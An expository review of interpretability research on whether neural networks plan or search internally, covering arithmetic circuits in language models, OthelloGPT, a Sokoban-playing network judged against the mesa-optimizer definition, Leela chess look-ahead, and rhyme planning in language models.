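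In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found even clearer reuse in Llama-3.1-8B. To work out which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Only 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2 percent of that layer's MLP, do much of the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. These neurons form groups, and each group handles a circle of a different size. When the researchers copied the internal result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February".

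The conversion to months was less reliable than the addition. When asked which month is twenty months after October, for example, the model answered incorrectly, although its internal activity indicated the correct sum, 30. Even when answering one short question, a model can pass the result of a widely reusable operation to another that works much less consistently.

### Othello without a board

In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs change color. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters, trained on lists of random legal moves. Its input contains only moves, but probes can read from its activations which squares are empty and which player holds each of the others. Editing the activations that represent the board changes the moves it predicts.

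*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) describes how the network might compute that board. One neuron roughly follows the rule that if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent of the player about to move. The rule does not apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board, and it is wrong when B4 or C4 actually belongs to the player about to move. Later layers then have to correct the board, and the network's estimates for many squares go back and forth before settling around the fifth layer.

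Other neurons use the board to find legal moves. There are 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make a move legal, and neurons in three of the later layers detected 75 percent of them almost perfectly. Switching off such a neuron in layers 3 to 6 usually had little effect. It lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5 percentage points, whereas each move in a position with ten legal moves should have a probability of about 10 percent. Neurons in the last layer tended to lower the probabilities of legal moves, perhaps to keep them equal. Some neurons responded mainly to how far the game had progressed, which is useful because corner moves are impossible at the start.

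The network's first choice of move is illegal about once in 10,000 predictions, while a simple program that follows the rules would never make this mistake. The researchers suggested that the heuristics might not cover rare positions, but did not test this. They also could not rule out that the network had also learned a compact algorithm.

There is only weak evidence that rules like the one for A4 build the whole board. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, the case study behind that rule, leaves the general claim for others to verify. A student tested it in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025) by matching neurons to rules of the form "these discs change color when a move traps them in this direction", then replacing the activity of all unmatched neurons with averages. If the rules were responsible, the right discs should still have changed color, but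 in most layers the result was no better than averaging every neuron.

This counts against only one set of rules, and the student warned that the code might contain an error. The same project found that attention heads copy each square's color from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that changed the color. That description predicted the attention layers' effect on a disc's color about 82 percent of the time. This is a single averaging method that covers the whole board, which is quite unlike a collection of local rules.

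### When many rules make one algorithm

A commenter on the 2024 Othello post pointed out that any algorithm can look like a bag of heuristics if it runs in parallel. For example, a known circuit design adds binary numbers of any length in a fixed number of steps. A column receives a carry if some column to its right produces one and every column in between passes it on, and the circuit checks this condition for all columns at once. Someone who saw only the individual checks would find many small, local rules.

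The commenter suggested a standard from complexity theory, under which a family of circuits counts as one algorithm if a single program can generate the circuit for every input size. By that standard, a network's rules would count as one algorithm if a short description could generate them all. One sentence about trapped discs generates all 1,036 arrangements in Othello, so the neurons that recognize them could be one rule written out many times. The A4 rule fits this explanation less well, because it leaves out conditions that the real rule requires.

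Rough rules followed by corrections may be close to the best method available to a network with OthelloGPT's architecture. A game can last 60 moves, and updating the board after each one would take up to 60 steps in a row, but the network has only eight layers. An early layer also cannot use the finished board from the previous move, because that board exists only in later layers.

By this standard, addition in these language models looks more like an algorithm than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. A few waves describe many of the neurons, and Llama-3.1-8B reuses the same small group of neurons for several tasks. With longer numbers, models also seem to keep track of carries. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) treats a digit one too low as a sign of a lost carry and a digit one too high as a sign of a false carry. According to *Close enough?* (2026), errors in ten-digit sums tend to be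 off by one because noise pushes the internal carry signal past a threshold. An imprecise procedure would make such errors, whereas a missing rule would produce errors concentrated on particular numbers.

The case for a bag of heuristics is stronger for multiplication and division than for addition, because Nikankin and colleagues also found many rules there and the helix explains less. Even for addition, finding circles inside a model doesn't show how the model uses them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models can learn several strategies for adding single-token numbers, and that the resulting representations depend partly on the training method. A model might also use more than one strategy at once. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found that heuristics explained models' comparisons, but allows that exact computation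 may exist alongside them.

### What arithmetic can show about planning

These results bear most directly on the claim that training favors compact solutions, which Wentworth's argument for general-purpose search relies on. Addition has a short exact procedure, and text contains plenty of examples of addition, yet the models learned many overlapping and somewhat unreliable rules. But Wentworth also expects training to produce procedures that serve many tasks, and the 28 shared neurons are a small example of such a procedure.

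The results are much weaker evidence about whether networks search. Adding two numbers doesn't require comparing alternatives, so we wouldn't expect an addition circuit to search. The rules raise and lower the scores of many possible answers at once, but nothing in the circuits described so far tests a candidate against the goal, for instance by checking whether 158 + 68 equals 226. OthelloGPT didn't need to plan either, since it learned from random games and only had to predict legal moves.

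The arithmetic experiments also required an immediate answer, so they don't show how a model adds when it can write out its work. The follow-up studies by Naganna, Feucht and their colleagues used models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Better evidence about planning has to come from tasks where a good first step depends on later ones, such as Sokoban, chess or writing a line of verse that must rhyme.

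## Networks found to look ahead: Sokoban, path-finding and chess

Either search or heuristics could explain why the DRC network succeeds at Sokoban and does better with extra computation time. Researchers have since read the network's plans from its internal activity and worked out much of how it makes them.

### Reading and changing a Sokoban plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. A network could do all this while improving a single plan, so these conditions don't require search in the narrow sense.

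Bush and colleagues guessed that the DRC network stores its plan square by square. They labeled each square with the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, using "never" where no such move happens. They then trained probes to predict these labels from the network's activity at a single square. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, too few to work out a plan itself. Probes given the level itself instead of the network's activity did far worse.

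When the labels are drawn as arrows on the level, they form routes from boxes to targets. The routes appear to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the network started with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target a box would go to. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait for five steps, the labels predicted its later moves more and more accurately, which could explain why thinking time helps. These observations suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but Bush and colleagues based that conclusion on examples rather than measurements.

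Stronger evidence that the plans affect behavior came from levels the researchers built with a short route and a long one. They edited the network's activity to mark the short route "never" and to point toward the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. The table compares the success rates of these edits in each of the network's three layers with those of edits that used random patterns.

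| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Player's route, random pattern | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random pattern | 32% | 31% | 4% |

The results for random patterns varied widely, but the difference is clear in the third layer. The network therefore looks ahead, using the future moves it represents to choose its current one. The edits don't show how it finds those future moves.

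### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) answered much of that question in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The DRC network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that matches the layout of the level. The paper identifies 59 of them as path channels. For example, a high value on one square of a "box right" channel means the network plans to push a box right from that square. Some path channels mainly cover the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can plan two pushes that use the same square at different times.

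The network builds a plan in four stages, which overlap in time:

1. It activates path channels next to the boxes and targets.
2. It extends these paths square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path mostly turns when it can't continue.
3. It prunes paths that run into obstacles. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a path and weaken it.
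4. It chooses between paths that leave a square in different directions. Each path suppresses the others, and the strongest wins.

In one large level, a path growing backward from the target went straight on at a junction, turned at a wall and then hit a second wall. The network pruned this path by spreading negative values back from the second wall until a different path from the junction took over and reached the box. When the researchers made the values at the second wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall. The same kind of change in 512 levels stopped the path from weakening 85 percent of the time in the long-term channels and 49 percent in the short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

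To test whether the path channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what selected channels had carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute them from the current picture. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

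This procedure closely resembles the earlier example of a grid network that marks squares outward from the goal, and it comes close to search in the narrow sense. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared in the network's activity and the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections through which the routes compete, both stayed active. In 2024, Taufeeque's team had reported with low confidence that the network does not generate several plans and choose the best. The later analysis shows that it does compare alternatives, at least for the route of a single box.

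The procedure also works on levels much larger than the 10-by-10 levels used in training. On larger grids, the activity in the path channels fades as a path gets longer. The researchers got the network to solve a 40-by-40 level by strengthening the weights that maintain and extend paths. (They report multiplying the weights by 1.4 in the main text but by 1.2 in the appendix, which shows the network getting stuck in a loop at 1.4.) The same change raised the largest zigzag level it could solve from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25, so its failures on large zigzags came at least partly from the fading signal. A collection of rules for particular layouts would not have improved in this way.

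Four other DRC networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and ways of extending paths. But the explanation doesn't cover what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player one square sometimes changes the plan.

### Whether the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that they have found an agentic mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of the term requires both search and an explicitly represented objective. The evidence for search is good. Taufeeque and colleagues' evidence for the objective is the strength of activity in the path channels, which works somewhat like an estimate of value. Targets raise this activity, obstacles lower it, and the network follows the path with the strongest activity.

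This internal value differs from the reward in training, which subtracted 0.1 for every step. The path channels don't represent the length of a path. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route tends to connect first. The researchers showed this by planting two unfinished paths in the network's activity, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the long path had three squares left and the short path still had two, it chose the short one.

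It is less clear that the network has an explicit objective in the sense relevant to the debate, because no known component represents the goal separately from the procedure for reaching it. The network's weights make paths grow from targets and stop at walls, so the aim of putting boxes on targets is part of the procedure. If the targets move, the network plans routes to their new positions. But it has no input for specifying a different goal, such as pushing every box into a corner or leaving one target empty. Researchers can force a different route by editing the network's activity, but this does not give it a new goal.

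The network can therefore be retargeted only to new arrangements of boxes, targets and walls in Sokoban, which makes it a good example of a search built for one domain. Calling it a mesa-optimizer is reasonable if a value built into the search counts as an explicit objective, but it is far from the module Wentworth expects, which would accept almost any goal.

The network's design also made this kind of search unusually easy to learn. Its grid-shaped memory and repeated use of the same layers, which transformers usually lack, suit a procedure that spreads from square to square. But Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a ResNet trained on Sokoban, so planning may not require the DRC design.

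### Backward chaining in a transformer

A small transformer can learn a similar procedure that uses a different layer for each step. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a six-layer network to find paths in trees. Each tree had 16 points, called nodes, branching out from a root, and each node had at most two children. The network received a shuffled list of the connections, the root and a goal at the end of a branch, and had to output the path from root to goal. It found the whole path in 99.7 percent of 15,000 new trees, without writing any steps other than the path itself.

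Suppose the root is node 1, its children are 2 and 3, and the children of 3 are 4 and 5. If the goal is 5, the network's first step from 1 must be to 2 or 3. Its first layer stores each node's parent alongside that node. Later layers work back from the goal, one parent per layer. One layer finds that the parent of 5 is 3, and the next finds that the parent of 3 is 1, so the network moves to 3.

Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining. One layer is used for preparation, so the other five can climb at most five levels of the tree. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced an attention head's output with its output for a different tree in which the same node lay at the relevant distance above the goal. If the explanation was right, this should have made no difference. The network performed nearly as well as before on paths of up to five steps.

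The network handles longer paths by building several pieces at once. It uses input positions that hold no useful information as working memory, starts a chain from a different node at each one, and then joins chains that overlap. Replacing the activity at these positions had almost no effect on paths of up to five steps but a large effect on longer ones. For cases it can't fully solve, the network also has a heuristic that favors children of the current node that have children of their own, because a childless node is a dead end unless it is the goal.

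This is a real algorithm, and it works for any goal in a tree of the right size. It doesn't need to compare alternatives, because a node may have two children but has only one parent, so there is only one path back from the goal. The result shows that a transformer can learn to work backward from a goal, but it is not evidence of search in the narrow sense. Working backward on a street map would involve choices, because many streets lead to the same intersection.

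A network that uses an algorithm within a fixed reach and a heuristic for harder cases does the opposite of falling back on search. Adding layers can extend that reach, and so can writing out more steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies one-layer transformers that write out the path from the goal to the root and then reverse it.

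### A future move inside a chess network

Researchers trained the path-finding network to study its internal workings. Leela's developers trained its network to play strong chess and did not design it to be easy to understand. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues studied a transformer version with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network normally guides a tree search, but they used it alone, so it chose each move in one forward pass. It treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token, which let the researchers look for information about a move on the squares involved in it.

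The researchers wanted chess positions that simple heuristics would get wrong. Starting with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, they removed those that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve and those that the main network couldn't. About 22,500 remained, each with one clearly best line of play.

In one of these puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on the square g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. If the network chooses the knight move because it leads to the rook move, its activity at h4 should affect that choice even though nothing moves there on the current turn.

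Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they found a small change to the position that affected the main network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched in activity from the changed position, one square in one layer at a time, and measured the effect on the correct move's log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to that move.

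In layer 10, patching the destination of the player's follow-up move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. For comparison, the researchers took the square with the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding the destinations of both moves and any square they had changed. Patching that square reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55, enough to lower 50 percent to 37 percent.

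One attention head often carries information from the follow-up move's destination back to the first move's destination. Removing this one connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. Blocking the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the follow-up move's destination reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles whose solutions continued beyond that move. The network therefore seems to use these heads to compute what the piece could do next.

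Finally, a probe identified the destination of the follow-up move with 92 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15 percent on a network with random weights, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself.

These results are strong evidence of look-ahead in difficult puzzles, but they provide little evidence about ordinary positions. In 83 percent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 percent of the original ones, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other selected puzzles. According to Jenner's online post about the paper, the mechanisms also seemed much less common in random positions.

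The paper also did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. Jenner strongly suspected that it sometimes does, but noted that a network could instead examine one promising line and play a safe move if that line failed. He thought it quite unlikely that Leela's network contains a retargetable search or a compact representation of its objective.

### Two lines of play and longer look-ahead

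In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told Filan about a small, unpublished test on a few positions where two different first moves led to checkmate. When the researchers disrupted the network's activity for one of these moves, it still evaluated the position as winning. When they disrupted both, its evaluation fell by more than the sum of the separate effects. The network seemed to treat either move as sufficient, but the researchers did not test this on a larger set of positions.

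Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested alternatives more systematically. He selected 609 puzzles in which the same Leela network gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the destination square of the follow-up move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. This comes close to the standard for search in the narrow sense, since the network represents two continuations and disrupting one shifts its choice toward the other. But two heuristics that each favor a different first move would produce the same effect.

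Cruz also reports look-ahead further into the future, up to seven moves. This count includes the current move and both players' moves, so it reaches the player's third move after the current one. The probe's accuracy on that third move was low, though better than on a random network. The head that carries information back from the next move can also carry it back from the one after that, which suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at different depths.

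However, the mechanism depends heavily on the type of puzzle. That head matters most when the opponent captures on the square the first move went to. When the opponent replies elsewhere, patching any single head has little effect. Lines that end in checkmate also rely on different heads from lines that don't. A general search routine would have little reason to work differently in these cases, so the network more likely has several specialized mechanisms. Cruz acknowledges that his results can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

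In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the computation of a newer Leela network into simpler components and traced how these contributed to each candidate move. The paths of computation for different moves ran largely in parallel, so the network considers several moves in a single pass. Yet in one position where White could checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen, the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8 percent and preferred a different move, a pawn capture, at 35.8 percent. Lin and colleagues attributed the mistake to giving too much weight to defense. Any search that checked the result of each legal move would have found the checkmate, so scoring several moves in parallel is not enough to show that a network searches.

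### Look-ahead or recognition of long patterns

A commenter on Jenner's post offered a different explanation for the patching results. The network might have learned that the knight sacrifice on g6 often works when the king is in the corner and a rook can reach h4. With more training, it would learn exceptions, such as a black knight that guards h4. Patching h4 would then remove information that the pattern depends on, even if the network doesn't look ahead to the rook move. The commenter thought the crucial difference was generalization, because a network that looks ahead could detect a new way to block the checkmate, while one that recognizes patterns would need similar examples in training.

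Jenner replied that heuristics and search form a continuum. The network might first learn the rule for those exact squares, then for the mirror image, then for any pawn that can't safely capture, and so on. He also noted that the same attention heads were active in a broad range of positions, which is evidence against the network memorizing each pattern separately.

The critic then tested Leela's network on composed chess problems, which authors invent to be surprising and which rarely resemble positions from games. The test used 1,895 problems with exactly one winning move, all with White to play. The network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of them. Two results counted against look-ahead:

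- Longer checkmates were not harder. The network actually solved them more often than shorter ones.
- The network showed little sign of knowing that it had found a win. It estimated White's chance of winning at about 40 percent in the problems it solved and 30 percent in those it didn't, and the length of the checkmate made no difference.

The result about length is weak evidence because the problems were not equally familiar. As the critic suggested, short problems probably have more surprising first moves, since their composers have fewer later moves to make clever. The result about confidence is stronger evidence because the move choice and the winning estimate come from the same main network. If that network had found a forced checkmate, the estimate should have been close to 100 percent.

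Jenner answered that the problems were probably too hard for Leela, which often chose the right first move because it looked natural, without finding why it worked. His own puzzles excluded many such cases, because the weaker network would also have chosen a natural-looking move. This explains the low confidence, but it also implies that the network does not search well enough to solve unfamiliar problems reliably. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength. The critic accepted that the network might combine patterns with some look-ahead but, unlike Jenner, thought a substantial role for deliberate calculation had been ruled out.

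The critic had also proposed a cleaner experiment: train a network both to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, but leave one type of checkmate out of the prediction training only. A network that looks ahead could still follow its own moves to the end and recognize the checkmate, while one that only recognizes patterns should fail. Jenner expected that even a network of heuristics might pass if both outputs shared most of their computation, so success would be hard to interpret.

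### Correct moves that later layers override

Leela's network can also find the right move and then play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) tested which move the network would choose after each layer by switching off all later layers. Playing strength rose from about 350 Elo points before the first layer to 1082 after eleven layers and 2268 after all fifteen. In many puzzles, however, the network would have chosen the correct move at an intermediate layer but chose a different one at the end. The researchers collected 8,648 of these, which they called forgotten puzzles.

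An intermediate layer could have chosen the right move by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The follow-up move's destination was again unusually important, and a probe identified it with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. They also cut the same connection in the attention head that carries information back from the follow-up move, using forgotten puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move was still the favorite one layer before the end. In 30 percent of these, the correct move stopped being the favorite. Look-ahead therefore contributes to some of these solutions, though heuristics may be enough for others.

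The correct move in a forgotten puzzle was usually aggressive, and 87 percent of the solutions involved a sacrifice. In 68 percent of cases, the network's final output replaced the correct move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that late layers apply a general preference for safety. To test this, they changed the activity near the end of the network so that it would give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

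This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves can hide the right answer, but the steering did more than reveal answers the network had already found. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network also solved 34 percent of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so a more aggressive network should do better on them even when it has not already found the answer. The same change let the network solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but made it fail 129 that it had previously solved.

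Leela's network probably makes these mistakes because it learned a preference for safety that works in most games and applies it to rare positions where it doesn't fit. Its late layers help in normal play, where the last one alone adds almost 600 Elo points. Flawed training targets don't explain the mistakes. The network learns to predict which moves a tree search will examine most, and when the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, the search spent an average of 93 percent of its visits on the correct move. Training would therefore have favored the solution if these positions had come up.

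Sandmann and colleagues place their result between findings that networks learn algorithms and the finding by Nikankin and colleagues that networks use heuristics for arithmetic. In Leela's network, look-ahead counts in favor of a move, but heuristics can outweigh it. A missed checkmate is therefore weak evidence that a network did not look ahead, and finding look-ahead in a network is not enough to predict what it will do.

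## Language models: planning within a pass and search written out as text

Unlike the chess and Sokoban networks, which learned from games with a fixed goal, a language model learns mostly by predicting the next token. Some text is still hard to write without looking ahead. For example, the second line of a rhyming couplet has to make sense and end with the right sound. A writer who ignores the rhyme until the last word may find that no rhyming word fits.

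### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In 2025 the Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers also traced how it writes couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts) for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

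They then tested whether these features affected what the model wrote. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit" much more often and changed the earlier words to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the added word 70 percent of the time. In the carrot poem, such a change had an effect only when made at the line break. The "rabbit" features also activated features for comparisons, which made the word "like" more probable.

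This is good evidence of look-ahead, because a representation of a future word influences the words before it. It is weaker evidence of search in the narrow sense. The model had two candidates, and suppressing one made the other more likely, but the researchers did not find it comparing the lines each would lead to. They also found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, perhaps because their tools missed some.

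Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, looked for the same behavior in 23 models that anyone can inspect, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. They calculated the average difference between a model's activity after lines with one rhyme and after lines with another, then added 1.5 times that difference to its activity at a single token near the end of the first line. Gemma 2 9B originally followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered toward "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

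Maar and colleagues tested whether models choose the words in the middle of a line to lead up to its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word, then had each model complete what was left. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so even small models seem to write toward a rhyme to some extent.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, applied a stricter test to Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found less planning. In what they call forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that fit the later one. In one task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an" before it reached "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the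 largest chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it. Switching off features for the planned word made "an" less likely. Some of the smaller models could work out an answer but did not make the earlier words fit it, and wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

Steering often changed the rhyme that the larger Qwen models produced in couplets, but the new middle of the line led to the new rhyme no better than the original middle did. The models seemed to start the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line break caused the model to retrieve the rhyme from the first line. The largest models prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night", in only a small minority of couplets.

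Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models have "piecemeal planning abilities" and no unified mechanism. Maar and colleagues likewise found that Gemma 2 9B uses different attention heads for rhymes and for answers to questions. Both results fit separate routines for separate domains better than a general-purpose planner. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why planning develops late. During ordinary training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" before its next prediction, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs removes this correction and may put more pressure on the model to plan.

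### Information a model stores and information it uses

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families store information about a future rhyme, and whether they use it. They trained probes to predict the second line's rhyming word from activity at the line break. In all three families, larger models showed stronger evidence of storing rhyme information there.

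They then used activation patching. For a first line ending in "fright", for example, they replaced the activity at one token with activity from the same line ending in "fear", and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". The table shows the results of replacing the activity in every layer for four of the models.

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word of line one | New rhyme after patching the line break |
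|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the rhyme information at the line break. Around layer 30 of 62, the position it relied on shifted from the first line's last word to the line break, and five attention heads carried most of the information across. The other 13 models relied on the first line's last word throughout. Patching that word would also work on a model that used the rhyme only when producing the rhyming word, so a high figure in the middle column is not evidence of planning.

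Maar and colleagues also found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma-3-27B, as well as in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B. But Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, and a model that stores no usable plan at the line break could still form one halfway through the line.

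This distinction also matters for longer texts. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) count as planning any information about upcoming text that they can decode from a model's activity. From the activity of Llama 3.2 3B at a paragraph break, they could reconstruct the next paragraph about as well as a model that had seen that paragraph's first five tokens. They usually recovered the general subject but few details. In Gemma 2 9B, information about the next topic mostly appeared at the break itself, with little in the tokens just before. Hanna and Ameisen object to this definition because a model's future output can be very predictable without a plan. For example, a model writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on only needs to add 2 each time.

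### Alternative paths and distant answers

How far ahead a network prepares depends on what its task requires. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small transformers on several tasks and compressed their internal activity into a limited set of codes. They then measured the mutual information between the codes for two parts of the computation,

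I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log( p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b)) ),

which is zero when knowing one code doesn't help predict the other. In an artificial language with grammatical rules, the activity before the first output token was much more informative about that token than about later ones. Ten tokens further on, the mutual information had dropped to about a fifth of its initial value.

The result was different for path-finding, where the network received a shuffled list of connections and had to write a path from a start node to a goal. When the path had two nodes between the start and the goal, the network's initial activity contained more information about the second than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the network works backward from the goal, as Brinkmann and colleagues' tree network does.

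Each of these problems had two correct paths and one incorrect path, with no nodes in common. After the network solved a problem by one correct path, the researchers checked how much its initial activity revealed about the other two. For short paths, that activity contained 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the incorrect one. For longer paths, the ratio was only 1.45, and the network solved 60 percent of the problems, compared with 92 percent for short paths.

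This result is what we would expect from search in the narrow sense, since a network that compares alternatives would need to represent more than one. But the result doesn't show that the network compares the paths, or even that it uses the second one. A procedure that spreads marks from the goal, as in the earlier grid example, would also leave traces of every correct path. These networks were trained specifically on path-finding, so they are weak evidence of what a general language model does with an unfamiliar problem.

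In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for plans in models that write out a chain of thought. In one of their 12 tasks, the model had to say whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a sequence. The researchers trained probes to predict the final answer from the model's activity at each point in its reasoning. The probes did little better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, when their accuracy jumped above 90 percent. On easier questions, early activity sometimes contained a rough signal of the answer, which the researchers attribute to pattern matching.

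When the models had to answer the counting question immediately, their performance was close to random. They therefore needed the written steps to reach the answer and were not simply writing down one they had already found. This check matters because a model can describe its reasoning incorrectly, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it explained how it added numbers.

### How a network can search by writing

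A model that prepares only its next step can still take part in a search, because it can read what it wrote earlier. In the 24 game, a player must combine four numbers, using each once, to make 24. Given 12, 13, 2 and 8, a model might write that 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 is 19, note that this is not 24, and start again. It might then observe that 3 × 8 is 24, look for a way to make 3 from the other numbers, and find 13 − 12 + 2.

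A model that writes out candidates, tests them against a goal and backtracks is searching even in the narrow sense. Yet each step could come from heuristics. One could produce a promising combination, others could do the arithmetic, and another could make a phrase like "let's try something else" more likely after a failure. The text records what the model has tried, somewhat like A*'s list of unexplored squares, so no single pass has to hold two candidates at once. The whole system resembles AlphaZero, except that no programmer wrote the search, and the network also determines what to try next and when to stop.

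*Planning with Transformers* (2026) describes a system that makes this division of labor explicit. A small language model reads one instruction from a structured text, updates the text and outputs a pointer to the next instruction, instead of writing a whole plan at once. The network works somewhat like a computer's processor, and the text can contain the planning procedure.

Some models reason over many steps without writing words. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, decoded the changing preferences of such a model as it answered multiple-choice questions. It first spread its probability over several answers, then favored one, and on 32 percent of questions later abandoned that favorite. It was more accurate on those questions than on the others. Replacing the wrong answers with implausible ones shortened the initial phase by 54 percent. The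 model seems to compare alternatives, though the question supplied them. A system that gradually accumulated evidence for each answer, without searching, could show the same pattern.

### How systematic the written search is

A model that can search in text may still do it badly. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, call an exploration systematic if every step follows the rules, it reaches a solution, and it contains no unnecessary steps. This standard is strict, since even A* often explores squares that turn out to be useless. But the reasoning models of early 2025 failed in more basic ways. They skipped parts of the problem, returned to the wrong point after a dead end, and repeated attempts that had already failed. In the 24 game above, Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept returning to the sum that makes 19 before it found the answer. Another model, QwQ-32B,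 went back and forth between two ideas 90 times and ran out of tokens.

Lu and colleagues use a simple model to show why such lapses may go unnoticed on easy problems. A solver explores a tree in which reaching a solution takes d choices between two branches. If q is its chance of not overlooking a branch at each choice, and the tree contains m solutions, its chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

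With q = 0.95 and 10 solutions, the solver almost always succeeds at a depth of 10, but its chance of success falls to 57 percent at a depth of 50 and 6 percent at 100. The formula treats the solutions as independent, which they wouldn't be if they shared branches. Even so, a sudden collapse on deep problems can come from a careless search as well as from having no search.

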